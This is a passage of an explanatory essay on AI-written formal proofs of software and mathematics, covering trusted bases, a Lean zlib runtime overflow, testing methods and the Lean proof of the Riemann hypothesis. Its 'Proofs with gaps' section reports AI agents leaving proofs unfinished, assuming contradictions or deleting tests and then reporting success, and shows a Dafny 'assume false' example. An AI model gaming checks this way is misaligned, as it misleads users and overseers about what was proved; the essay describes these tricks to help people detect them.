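The agents in *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) wrote the software as well as the proofs. They built security software in Ada/SPARK, a programming language and verifier used for safety-critical systems. The programs run without an operating system. The agents reportedly met 49,280 proof obligations.

That number is less impressive than it sounds because many obligations in SPARK are small. For example, a line that adds 1 to a table entry produces at least two obligations, to prove that the entry's position lies inside the table and that the new value isn't too large to store. Proving all such obligations rules out whole classes of faults, including memory errors and crashes, which attackers often exploit. The researchers also proved that parts of the software match a mathematical model of what they should compute.

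One fault got past all of this. SSH is a protocol for logging in to a remote computer, and its standard, RFC 4253, prescribes how each side derives its encryption keys:

key = HASH(K, H, letter, session ID).

K is a secret that both sides share, H is a fingerprint of their opening exchange, and the letter shows what the key is for. An agent swapped two of the fields in this step, as if it had put the session ID before the letter. The program was still free of crashes, and the agents proved every obligation. The opening handshake with OpenSSH, the most widely used SSH software, succeeded, but the first encrypted packet failed because the two sides had derived different keys.

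Since every proof succeeded, no specification in the project can have required the order given in the standard. Testing the agents' software against another copy of itself would also have missed the fault, because both copies would have derived the same wrong keys. The fault showed up only when the software connected to a program that other people had written from the same standard.

The researchers conclude that their software's reliability came from several layers of checking, and that "an agent can only achieve what it receives feedback on". Proofs gave the agents feedback on memory and on whether the software agreed with the model, but only OpenSSH gave them feedback on whether the model agreed with the rest of the world. Other verified software has had similar surprises, including a bug in a verified version of the compression library zlib.

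### Comparing AI with human effort

Another project shows how much an expert can gain by working with a model. Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore used Lean to verify the borrow checker of Move, a language for programs that manage assets on a blockchain. The borrow checker rejects programs that might misuse references to data. According to Lean FRO (2026), the work took 27 working days and produced 39,000 lines of Lean, about the length of the first version of CompCert. Claude handled routine cases, repeated patterns and broken proofs, but Sergey had to supply new proof strategies. Reasoning about function calls alone took two days. His proof is about a formal description of the checker, so it does not show that the code in use follows that description.

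| Project | What the proof is about | Reported effort with AI | Effort without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | machine code of a small test program | four weeks, cost undisclosed | "years", by DeepMind's estimate |
| curve25519-dalek | Rust source code, contracts supplied | 11.4 hours and $466.99 | three people for five months |
| Move borrow checker | a formal description in Lean | 27 working days | five to six months, estimated |

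Only the middle row compares the AI's work with a project that people actually carried out, and there the AI started with the contracts. In the other two rows, the people who did the work with AI also estimated how long it would have taken without it. Nobody has tested those estimates, though they may well be right. Sergey's figures suggest that he worked roughly four to five times as fast as he would have without AI, a much smaller gain than the comparison for curve25519-dalek implies. The difference makes sense if AI saves the most time on proofs and the least on deciding what to prove and how.

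### A textbook, a drone and some circuits

Three other projects test AI-written proof on different material, though the evidence for them is thinner. In *lf-lean*, the company Theorem had AI agents translate *Logical Foundations*, a textbook on program proofs, from Rocq into Lean, and they succeeded with 97 per cent of its 1,276 statements. A translation counts as correct only if a machine-checked proof shows that it matches the original, so the researchers could define correctness once for the whole project instead of writing a specification for each statement. The same method could help companies move old software to a new language, with the old program serving as the specification. But the new program would inherit the old one's bugs, and most old software is much less tidy than a textbook.

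*Lean Squad*, a group of AI agents that apply Lean to existing projects, reportedly found bugs in the software of a drone autopilot. No public standard prescribes everything an autopilot should do, so agents working on one have to infer much of the intended behaviour from the code and its documentation. When a proof fails, the code may be wrong or the agents may have misunderstood it. Engineers can usually find out which by running the program on the input in question. Formal methods can therefore be useful for finding bugs even if the specification is imperfect and nobody ever completes the proof, because a confirmed bug is still worth fixing.

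Harmonic says that its prover Aristotle, which came second to Aleph on VeriSoftBench, can also verify programs in C and circuits in Verilog, a language for describing hardware. Both would be valuable, because much existing software is written in C and faults in finished chips can be expensive to correct. This is the company's own claim, and an independent test would need to establish how large the programs were and who wrote the specifications.

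### Why cryptography came first

The strongest results all concern cryptographic or security software, partly because such software is important and partly because most of it implements a published standard. RFC 8439, for example, leaves hardly any doubt about what ChaCha20 should compute, and testing against independent programs such as OpenSSH can reveal a misreading. The standards also change slowly, so a specification stays useful for years.

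The code is also small for its importance. A few thousand lines can protect the messages of hundreds of millions of people, which justifies an effort that would make little sense for a shop's customer list. An encryption function takes bytes and returns bytes, without a screen, a database or an unpredictable user. Much larger programs depend on many more parts that nobody has specified.

Finally, experts decided what to prove. Jonathan Katz co-wrote both the Signal paper and a standard textbook on cryptography, and writing the contracts for curve25519-dalek required someone who understands elliptic curves. The Signal researchers had that expertise, a published protocol and years of earlier analysis, but still spent most of their effort on specifications. The shop owner who wants to remove duplicate customers has an easier program to verify, but has no standard that defines a duplicate and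 no expert to review the definition.

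## How can a program be proved correct and still fail?

The Ada/SPARK security software failed on its first encrypted packet because no specification defined the order of the fields that go into a key. Weak specifications are a familiar cause of such failures, but a proof depends on much else. Its *trusted base* is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what it is supposed to mean, and an error in any part of that base can make a proved program fail.

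### What a proof takes for granted

| Part of the trusted base | What the proof assumes | How the program can fail if that is false |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The formal statement describes what people want | It does the wrong thing, exactly as specified |
| Model of the language and hardware | Code and processor follow the rules in the model | It behaves in a way that the model leaves out |
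| Checker | No faulty proof gets through | Any fault is possible, because the theorem may be false |
| Compiler | The machine code does what the source code does | Correct source code becomes faulty instructions |
| Runtime | The supporting code for memory and files works | It crashes or corrupts memory, though its own code is right |
| Unverified neighbouring code | The proved part receives only inputs that its preconditions allow | The proved part receives other inputs, and the theorem no longer applies |

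Gaps in the model are hard to notice. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* gives the example of an encryption library that takes a different path depending on a bit of the secret key. An attacker can learn that bit by measuring how long the library takes. A proof that the library computes the right output will still succeed if the model doesn't describe timing.

Compilers and checking programs have bugs too. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes experiments in which Anthropic's researchers used AI to find unknown bugs in the Rust compiler and the Linux eBPF verifier. The verifier checks whether small programs are safe to run inside the core of the operating system, so a bug in it can let a harmful program run.

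Researchers can remove a part from the trusted base by writing a proof that doesn't rely on it. The Signal proof starts from machine code, so it doesn't rely on the compiler. Anthropic and the company Theorem took the same approach when they had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, adds that programs in every language end up as machine code, so one model of the processor can serve for all of them. But the proofs then depend on that model and on a model of how Linux runs a program. RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* reports that the 123 proofs apply only to single-threaded programs for RISC-V processors in a simplified Linux.

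### A verified compression library and a 23-byte buffer

The library zlib compresses data in countless programs. Kim Morrison of Lean FRO had Claude convert it from C to Lean with very little guidance, which according to Pant took about a week. The work had four stages:

1. Claude wrote a readable Lean version of the zlib format, including its core algorithm, DEFLATE.
2. The Lean version passed zlib's existing tests.
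3. Claude proved its main properties as theorems, in about 32,000 lines of proof.
4. Claude started on a faster version, with a proof that it is equivalent to the readable one. This stage was unfinished when de Moura described the project.

The main theorem covers every compression level and all data smaller than 1 GiB (2^30 bytes):

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data.

The size limit comes from Claude's proof, not from compression. The proof relied on a fixed maximum number of steps, so Claude chose a size limit for which that maximum was large enough. De Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed the limit.

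The theorem is useful because a compression library must not lose data. But it would also be true of two functions that return their input unchanged and compress nothing. Users need other evidence, such as the tests, to know that the Lean version can exchange files with other zlib programs. The theorem also covers only data that the library itself has compressed, so it doesn't cover a file specially constructed by an attacker.

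Kirancodes used such files in an experiment described in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. A Claude agent attacked the Lean library, mainly by *fuzzing*, or running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any make it fail. Kirancodes first removed the theorems and documentation, because the agent might have given up if it knew the code was verified. In about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers ran the library nearly 106 million times. The agent also wrote 48 malicious files based on known attacks on zlib. It found no memory errors in the library's own code, but it found two other faults.

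A ZIP file of only 156 bytes could trigger each fault. The header of a ZIP file gives the size of the compressed contents, and the library's archive code requested that much memory without checking the figure against the file's actual size. If the header gave a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), the program ran out of memory and crashed. Nobody had proved anything about the archive code, so this crash did not contradict any theorem.

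The other fault was in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that handles memory and files for Lean programs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24, because it needs 24 for its own records. The sum wraps round if it doesn't fit in 64 bits. If the header claims the largest possible size, 2^64 − 1, the runtime reserves

(2^64 − 1 + 24) mod 2^64 = 23 bytes.

It then reads the file into this space as if there were room for 2^64 − 1 bytes, and writes past the end. This is a *buffer overflow*, which attackers often use to corrupt a program's memory. The bug affected every version of Lean up to then, and a five-line program could trigger it. A fix was awaiting approval when kirancodes published the result.

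The theorem about compression is still true, because it concerns the Lean functions and not the C++ code that reserves memory for them. A size check in the archive code would have protected this library, but other Lean programs would still have been exposed to the fault in the runtime.

The results for the library's own code are impressive, since versions of zlib in C and C++ have had memory errors for decades. However, Lean's rules already exclude many such errors, so the experiment does not show how much the theorems contributed.

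### Where earlier verified software failed

Compilers allow a clearer comparison because several of them do the same job. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues presented Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They translated each program with several compilers and ran the results. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler had translated the program incorrectly.

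According to Keles, this method found 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in Clang, two widely used compilers. It found far fewer in CompCert, the compiler with a correctness proof, but GCC and Clang are much larger, so comparing the totals exaggerates the difference. As kirancodes notes, Yang and colleagues found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end, which reads the source code, but none in its verified optimization stages, which make programs faster. The absence of bugs in the verified stages is stronger evidence that the proof worked than the totals are.

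Distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network, depend more on things that nobody has verified. Fonseca and colleagues studied three verified systems, IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi, in 2017. Through code review and testing they found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results. Colyer (2017), in *An empirical study on the correctness of formally verified distributed systems*, summarizes where the bugs were:

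- Most were in the code that connects the verified program to its surroundings. If a proof assumes that the network never delivers a message twice, for example, this code has to make that true.
- Two were in the specifications.
- Others were in the verification tools, and could make a tool report success when the proof had failed. None of these was in a tool's core components.

Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the verified systems' protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, but they found protocol bugs in every unverified system they examined. Colyer points out that this comparison isn't quite fair. The unverified systems had many users, who had exposed them to all sorts of unusual conditions, whereas the verified ones had seen much less use and may have contained more undiscovered bugs in their connecting code.

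That code is usually only a few hundred lines long, so engineers can review and test it thoroughly if they know that the proof does not cover it.

### Proofs with gaps

AI agents sometimes leave part of a proof unfinished, or add an assumption that makes the proof easy, and then report success. Antithesis (2026), which sells software testing, expects agents to keep trying to cheat, for example by deleting tests. The company has a commercial interest in this prediction, but some agents on AlgoVeri cheated in a similar way by assuming a contradiction in their proofs.

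The computer scientist Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, is less worried, because a proof checker makes it "virtually impossible to sneak an invalid proof past" it. This is true of invalid steps, but proof tools also let authors skip steps, as Lean does with `sorry`. The following program uses a similar command in Dafny:

```
method Largest(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures m in a
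  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |a| ==> a[k] <= m
{
  m := 0;
  assume {:axiom} false;
}
```

This program has the same specification as the earlier largest-element program, but it returns 0 for every list. Dafny accepts it because the last line assumes a contradiction, from which anything can be proved.

People also leave gaps in specifications and proofs. Symbolic Software (2026) claims to have found three errors in Cryspen's verified cryptographic library, libcrux. Two were in the mathematical specification of an encryption standard, and one was in a proof that Cryspen's documentation listed as complete. Cryspen had said shortly before that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. The two companies were in a bitter dispute, and this is only one side's account. They may also have meant different things by a bug, since code can match a faulty specification perfectly.

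Users can detect gaps by listing every assumption behind a proof. Lean has a command that prints the axioms, or unproved statements, on which a theorem depends, including those used by its lemmas. Most proofs need at most three standard axioms. If the list includes `sorryAx`, at least one step is unproved. Rocq has a similar command, and Dafny can list the assumptions in a program. A user can read such a list in seconds, even if the proof has a million lines.

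The list won't reveal an assumption in the theorem itself, such as an added precondition that the input is already sorted. Lean's comparator tool catches such changes by comparing the theorem with the user's trusted copy. It also checks the definitions the theorem uses. Without this check, an agent could redefine "in order" to be true of every list, and any output would then satisfy the unchanged sentence "the output is in order".

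Finally, the checker may have a bug. Keles reports that when a new Lean proof appears, people now consider whether a language model might have exploited a bug in the kernel. The best protection is to check the proof again with an independently written kernel. Pant mentions open-source kernels for Lean in C++, Rust and Lean itself. An invalid proof would have to exploit a flaw in each of them, which is unlikely unless they share a mistake. De Moura adds that the company supplying the AI should not also control the checker, because it would have a conflict of interest.

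### What testing can still find

None of these checks would have revealed the overflow in the Lean runtime, because the proof was correct. Testing could reveal it because a test exercises the compiled program, the runtime, the operating system and the processor together.

*Differential testing* runs two programs on the same inputs and compares their outputs, as Csmith's creators did with compilers. Amazon Web Services uses it for Cedar, its open-source language for rules about who may do what. The company has a formal model of Cedar in Lean, but its customers use a separate program written in Rust. Pant reports that engineers compare the two on about 100 million random inputs every night and release a new version only if the outputs match.

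The model supplies the correct answer for every test, so nobody has to work out the answers by hand. But the tests do not prove that the production program always agrees with the model. If the two disagreed on one in a billion of the inputs the test generator produces, one night's tests would miss the problem about 90 per cent of the time, and 30 nights' tests about 5 per cent of the time. An attacker can search deliberately for the rare input. The engineers accept this risk so that they can keep the production program in Rust without proving that it matches the model.

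*Known-answer tests* compare a program's output with an answer published by somebody else. RFC 8439, the standard for ChaCha20, includes sample keys and messages with the correct encrypted results. A program will probably fail these tests if its author misread the standard, even if its formal specification contains the same mistake.

Fuzzing is good at finding crashes and memory errors but often misses wrong answers, because a program that returns a wrong answer usually keeps running. Anthropic tested several methods on 21 known errors of this kind in programs such as the database SQLite. It gave its model, Claude Mythos 5, the source code and asked it to find an input that exposed each error. The table shows the number of errors found, according to Help Net Security.

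| Method | Model had only the code | Model also knew which rule the code broke |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the code | 11 | 20 |
| Writing an informal proof of correctness | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with the model's help | 0 | 1 |

Newer models could recall most of the errors disclosed by 2024 without seeing the code, so Claude may have remembered some of the older ones from its training data. Even so, knowing the rule helped a lot.

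The absence of memory errors in the Lean zlib is also weak evidence that it always returns the right data, but the theorem shows that it does for data under 1 GiB.

Proof can in turn find faults that fuzzing is unlikely to reach. In their work on the 123 libraries, Anthropic and Theorem had Claude turn existing fuzz tests into specifications and then try to prove that the code never crashes. According to RBC-Ukraine, they found a bug in an image decoder that appears only with almost 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. Fuzzers normally try small inputs so that they can run millions of them.

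### Does proof repay the effort?

Will Wilson, the head of Antithesis, became known at FoundationDB, a company that tested its database by simulating years of problems (Lazarus, *Fortune*, 2026). According to Inc. Russia, he says that proof cannot protect software from hardware failures or its users' mistakes. He also says that Antithesis spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and that its own tests then found more faults in the verified code.

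Wilson is right about hardware and users. His company's experience is plausible, but he has a financial interest in reporting it because he sells the alternative. His account also does not identify the code or the faults, so readers cannot tell whether the specification was weak, the proof had gaps or the faults were in code that the proof did not cover.

Supporters of verification can reply that a proof narrows down where faults can be. If the Lean zlib returned the wrong data for a small file it had compressed itself, engineers could ignore the compression algorithm and investigate the compiler, the runtime and the rest of the trusted base. The studies of compilers and distributed systems support this, since the faults they found were outside the verified parts. Narrowing the search helps less when the trusted base is large, because a fault in a runtime or an operating system can still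 take a long time to find.

Wilson's company, Antithesis, uses both approaches. Its *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026) describes how the company used AI to write formal models of two software libraries that keep groups of servers in agreement, and combined these models with its own testing.

AI could make it easier to forget what a proof doesn't cover. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, warn that developers may feel falsely secure if AI writes their specifications. Keles argues that "formally verified" used to be a fairly reliable label because few researchers could produce such proofs, and their colleagues examined the results closely. Now that AI has made proofs plentiful, he wants people to drop the label and instead state which properties they have proved and what the proof relies on. For the Lean zlib, they would state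 that it recovers any data under 1 GiB that it has compressed, provided Lean's compiler and runtime work correctly. They would also state that nobody has proved anything about its archive code.

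## Can AI systems explain a proof so that a person can judge it?

Keles advises stating what a proof establishes and what it relies on, but this helps only if the reader understands the statement. An explanation doesn't have to justify every step, because the checker has already verified them. What else it can leave out depends on what the reader wants to do with the program.

### What users and maintainers need

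Someone who relies on a program needs to know what the theorem states, what its terms mean, what it assumes and what it leaves out. For the largest-element program, this information fits in a short table.

| The reader needs | For the largest-element program |
|---|---|
| The statement | The program finishes and returns a number that is in the list and that no element exceeds |
| The definitions | A list is a finite sequence of whole numbers, which can be of any size and can repeat |
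| The assumptions | The list is not empty, and Dafny, its solver and its compiler work correctly |
| What it leaves out | Speed, memory use and what happens if the list is empty |

The table doesn't mention the loop, because a user can rely on the result without knowing how the program finds it. A programmer who maintains the program also needs the loop invariant. Suppose she wants to simplify the first line from `m := a[0]` to `m := 0`. Her tests will pass if they use only positive numbers. But the invariant requires `m` to be in the list, and 0 may not be. For the list −3, −1, the new program would return 0. Dafny would reject the change, but she can see why from the invariant. She can also see that it is safe to start the loop at position 1, because `m` already holds the first element.

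Mathematicians are more like the maintainer, since they want to use a proof's ideas elsewhere. *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, in The New Indian Express, quotes a 1994 essay by William Thurston, who judged mathematical work by whether it "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about mathematics". By that standard, a proof that no person has read is of little use, even if it is certain to be correct.

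### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

Such a proof appeared on 20 November 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the points where it equals 0) are closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. For every complex number s:

if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2.

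Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean instead of a traditional proof, which he said would be far too long for anyone to check. A day later, Lean FRO had "full confidence" in it. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) describes how members of the Lean community and Andrew Sutherland of MIT checked the proof:

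1. They compiled all 175,187 files without errors.
2. Two comparison tools confirmed that the theorem was identical to the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib.
3. They confirmed that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.
4. They ran the proof through independent checkers, including a kernel in Rust called nanoda.

The second step shows a reader what Alpöge proved. People had written and published a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib before this proof existed, as Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. A mathematician can read this short statement and ignore the millions of lines behind it. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes James Maynard of Oxford, who was almost certain that the proof was correct but advised care about "making sure that a Lean verification is proving the thing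 that you want".

None of this explained why the hypothesis is true. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge admitted he did not yet understand all the arguments. In HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University expects that a proof that passes the computer's check will very probably satisfy him too, but adds that he still has to do the work of understanding it. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. His objection concerns how mathematicians should behave and does not cast doubt on the theorem.

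Line count is a poor measure of how hard a proof is to understand. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 129 pages long, and specialists understand it. TechRadar's *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* reports that Claude's Lean version has 13 million lines.

Five days after Alpöge's announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to cut the Riemann proof to about 76,000 lines, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. They also released a more readable version of about 300,000 lines. HeadTopics' *Riemann hypothesis* gives 113,000 and 477,000 lines, probably because it counts comments and blank lines. By either count, the more readable version is about four times as long as the shortest one.

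### The Stacks Project, where the explanation came first

The Stacks Project is an open-source reference work on algebra and geometry that mathematicians have been writing since 2005. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that agents built by the company Axiom Math translated its roughly 7,654 pages into about 16 million lines of Lean, or about 2,100 lines per page. A reader who wants to know why a theorem is true can still consult the original page. The Lean version is for agents, which Ashvin Swaminathan of Axiom says can read it and build on it.

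A person who relies on one of the Lean theorems needs to know that its definitions match those in the book. The results build on one another, so a mistake in a basic definition would change the meaning of everything that uses it. Such a mistake would probably make some later theorem false, and its proof would then fail. But a definition that differs from the book's only in a rare case might not cause any proof to fail.

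### Putting the theorem into ordinary language

Back-translation, which can help people find mistakes in a specification, can also explain a specification that is correct. To do this reliably, an AI system should:

1. start from the exact statement that the checker accepted, and ignore any comments about it
2. replace technical terms with their definitions until the reader knows every word
3. give each condition its own sentence
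4. add the assumptions behind the proof, including any unproved statements.

The theorem about the Lean version of zlib is a good test. In one version, which Lean's developers showed in their slides, the person calling the program chooses a size limit, which replaces the fixed limit of 1 GiB. In simplified form:

if size(data) ≤ limit, then decompress(compress(data, level), limit) = data.

A model might explain a theorem about decompression as "decompressing a file always restores the original". This is easy to read but wrong. If the caller limits the output to one megabyte and the original file is two megabytes, the theorem doesn't guarantee that decompression will restore it. A correct explanation would add "provided that the limit is at least the size of the original file".

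Similarly, the shop owner might read in a model's explanation that the largest-element program "returns the largest element". She uses it to report the biggest order of each day. On a day without orders, the program tries to read the first element of an empty list and crashes. The theorem is still true because it covers only non-empty lists, but the explanation left out that condition, so she expected the program to work for any list.

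Leaving a condition out of an explanation is more dangerous than leaving out part of the result. Without the condition, the theorem seems stronger than it is, so the user may rely on something that nobody has proved. If the explanation omits part of the result, such as the fact that the number returned is in the list, the theorem seems weaker than it is, and the user might do some unnecessary checking.

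People also misstate problems. The mathematician Paul Erdős discussed problem 124, as it is now numbered on a list of his problems, in three papers. According to Terence Tao, quoted in Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025), two of the papers left out an important condition, and without it the problem follows from a known result. Mathematicians overlooked this for years. In November 2025, Harmonic announced that its prover Aristotle had solved the problem, and a proof checker accepted the solution, but Aristotle had solved the easier version without the condition. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a theorem that results from such a mismatch between the stated and intended problems as "true and off target".

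No proof checker verifies the explanation. Software can keep the explanation from omitting preconditions by copying each one directly from the formal statement. A reader may not understand `|a| > 0`, which means that the list is not empty, but will at least see that there is a condition to ask about. A second model could also translate the explanation back into a formal statement without seeing the theorem, and a prover could try to derive that statement from the theorem. If the explanation said "the program returns the largest element of every list", the derivation would fail, because the theorem covers only non-empty lists. But the second model might add the missing condition itself, since an empty list has no largest element, and the check would then miss the omission.

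Evidence on how much explanations help is limited. Explanatory comments brought no overall benefit in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, and the back-translation tool that Amster and colleagues tested missed some faulty specifications. Both experiments used short specifications, but someone who relies on a large program may have to judge dozens of theorems. Even a low error rate matters with that many. If a model had an independent 95 per cent chance of explaining each of 20 theorems correctly, it would explain all 20 correctly only about 36 per cent of the time.

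### Summarizing the structure of a proof

A maintainer or mathematician who wants to know why a theorem is true needs an outline of its proof. Lean projects often use a *blueprint*, which Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes as a map of all the formalized statements and how they depend on one another. Kontorovich's project on the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer among larger numbers, used a blueprint to divide the work so that software engineers with a few free hours at the weekend could each pick a statement to prove.

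Readers can use a blueprint in the opposite direction, starting with the main theorem, looking at the few results it uses directly, and following only the ones they don't understand. A maintainer can also use it to see which theorems a change to a lemma might affect. Software can extract these dependencies from the finished proof, so readers don't need to rely on a model's account of them.

A map doesn't show which steps matter most, though. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem uses about 29,500 smaller theorems, and many of them are probably routine. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* explains that human authors learn from months of failed attempts which steps are essential, and write with that in mind. Tao calls the knowledge that surrounds a proof its "penumbra", and someone who reads only the Lean code has to reconstruct it.

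Mathematicians began to do this for the Riemann proof within days. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo explained the main argument in 15 steps. One central idea is to construct objects that are highly divisible but cannot be very large. As a simple example of how these two properties conflict, the only whole number from 0 to 999 that is divisible by 1,000 is 0.

Olga Holtz of Berkeley then published a six-page note, which MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) describes in detail. It divides the proof into two parts:

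1. If a certain inequality about prime numbers holds, then the Riemann hypothesis is true.
2. The inequality holds.

The inequality concerns a weighted sum over primes, sampled only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. It requires an average of these samples to grow no faster than T^(2+ε), for every positive ε. A zero of the zeta function in the wrong place would make the sum swing upwards enough to break this limit, so if the limit holds, there is no such zero.

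Holtz proves only the first part, using results known before Alpöge's announcement. She relies on the Lean proof for the second part, which is the hardest. Readers can therefore check the first part by hand and know exactly what they are trusting the computer for. She wrote the note with help from ChatGPT, but at six pages it is short enough for specialists to check thoroughly.

Longer explanations are harder to trust. Root.cz reports that two attempts to write out the whole proof in ordinary mathematical language are 1,687 and 1,155 pages long. AI did much of the writing, and nobody had yet completed an independent review of either. Claude also wrote the explanations that accompany the shortened Lean code. A misunderstanding in these texts would not affect the theorem, but it could mislead a mathematician using the method elsewhere.

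Experts can sometimes find a much better explanation than the AI system provided. In October 2026, OpenAI released a 49-page proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. A few weeks later, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that he had condensed the argument to half a page. Live Science's *AI's failed attempt to crack the Riemann hypothesis* describes how Youness Lamzouri confirmed an earlier result by Claude with a more intuitive method and then went further. Famous problems attract experts willing to do this work, but few will volunteer to simplify the proof of a shop's stock-keeping program.

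### Examples and counterexamples

Concrete cases can show more clearly than a paraphrase what a theorem about a program covers. Good cases include ordinary inputs, unusual inputs that the theorem allows, and inputs that break each condition. Four cases are enough for the largest-element program.

| List | What happens | What the reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 9, 4 | returns 9 | the ordinary case |
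| −3, −1 | returns −1 | negative numbers are allowed |
| 5, 5 | returns 5 | the largest number may occur twice |
| empty | crashes | the theorem does not cover this case |

A model can suggest these cases, but the program determines the results, so the reader doesn't have to trust the model about them. Such examples also helped the programmers who tested TiCoder. Examples can still mislead if the model chooses only easy ones. Without its last row, for example, the table would omit the same case as the explanation that the program "returns the largest element".

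### Explaining why a proof failed

When a proof attempt fails, the program may be wrong, the specification may be wrong, or the proof may lack a fact. An AI system can look for the cause in three steps:

1. Search for an allowed input on which the program violates the specification, and run the program on it.
2. If the violation is real, show the user the input, the output and the requirement it breaks.
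3. If the search finds nothing, show the maintainer the unproved goal and the fact that seems to be missing.

Suppose a programmer accidentally reverses the comparison in the largest-element program, so that it replaces `m` whenever it finds a smaller number. Dafny reports that the loop may not preserve the invariant. Most users would not understand this message, but they would understand that the program returns 3 instead of 9 for the list 3, 9, 4.

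Now suppose the program is correct, but its author forgot the invariant that `m` is in the list. Dafny reports that it cannot prove the postcondition. An automatic search for a counterexample might suggest that the loop could end with `m` equal to 10 on the list 3, 9, 4. That state satisfies the remaining invariants, since 10 is at least as large as every element, but it never occurs when the program runs. A model should explain that the proof needs the missing invariant. If it reported the value 10 as a bug, the maintainer would look for a fault that does not exist.

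Even a real counterexample shows only that the program and specification don't match. In the Maestro experiment on network flow, the system changed the program because it treated the specification as fixed. A user who sees the counterexample's input and output can decide whether to change the program or the specification.

### Keeping the specification beside the documentation

An explanation can also become wrong when the program changes. This is a particular danger in *unsafe* Rust, which lets programmers do things that the compiler can't check for memory errors. According to Lean's developers, unsafe code accounts for about two-thirds of vulnerabilities in Rust software, yet programmers record its safety conditions only in comments. A typical comment might be "the index must be less than the length of the list". If somebody changes the code so that this condition is no longer enough, the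 compiler doesn't warn them that the comment is out of date.

A Google team is building a tool called Anneal to deal with this. Programmers write Lean specifications inside the comments that document their Rust code:

- A `spec` block specifies what ordinary code should do.
- An `unsafe(axiom)` block gives the preconditions and postconditions of an unsafe operation whose inner workings the proof does not examine.
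- A type invariant records a condition that every value of a data type must satisfy, for example that the number of items never exceeds the space reserved for them.

Aeneas, the tool Microsoft uses for SymCrypt, translates the Rust code into Lean for the proof. If a later change makes the code violate its specification, the proof will fail. The `unsafe(axiom)` blocks also show maintainers which facts the proof assumes without proving.

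Lean still doesn't check the English sentences in the comment. The documentation could state that a function accepts any index while the Lean block beside it requires an index less than the length. A reviewer who reads Lean is more likely to notice the mismatch when the two are together, but most users will read only the English. Google's team designed Anneal for AI agents, and Google's coding tool Antigravity has used Anneal to write unsafe Rust and prove it sound. That demonstration was about what agents can prove, so it isn't evidence that people understand the documentation better.

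## How much of the world's software could be verified this way?

Anneal and similar tools help people prove programs correct one at a time. Mathematicians have known since the 1950s that nobody can build a single tool that takes any program and any requirement and always answers correctly whether the program meets it.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about properties of what programs do, as opposed to how their text looks. "Returns the largest element of every non-empty list" is such a property. "Is less than 100 lines long" is not, because two programs can behave identically and differ in length. A property is *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others don't. Rice's theorem states:

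for every non-trivial property of what programs do, no algorithm correctly decides, for every program, whether the program has it.

The proof relies on a result that goes back to Turing's work in 1936: no algorithm can decide, for every program M and input x, whether M ever finishes when it runs on x. Suppose somebody had a tool that could always tell whether a program returns the largest element of every non-empty list. They could take any M and x and write a new program, T, which does two things when it receives a list:

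1. It runs M on x and ignores the result.
2. It returns the largest element of the list.

If M finishes, T reaches the second step and is correct. If M runs forever, T never returns anything and is incorrect. We could therefore use the tool to find out whether M finishes, so the tool cannot exist. To adapt the argument to another property, we replace the second step with a program that has that property. If a program that never returns anything also has that property, we apply the argument to the opposite property.

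Rice's theorem excludes only a tool that is always right and never gives up. It doesn't prevent anyone from proving a particular program correct, and an algorithm can still check a finished proof, as Lean's kernel does. A tool can also judge many programs and give up on the rest, as Dafny does when its solver fails to prove something true.

For some requirements, there are programs that can't be proved either to meet them or to fail them. Otherwise, a tool could decide whether any program meets any requirement by searching through all possible proofs, from the shortest upwards, until it found one or the other, and no such tool can exist. But people usually have some idea why the programs they write work, and a sound reason can usually be turned into a proof.

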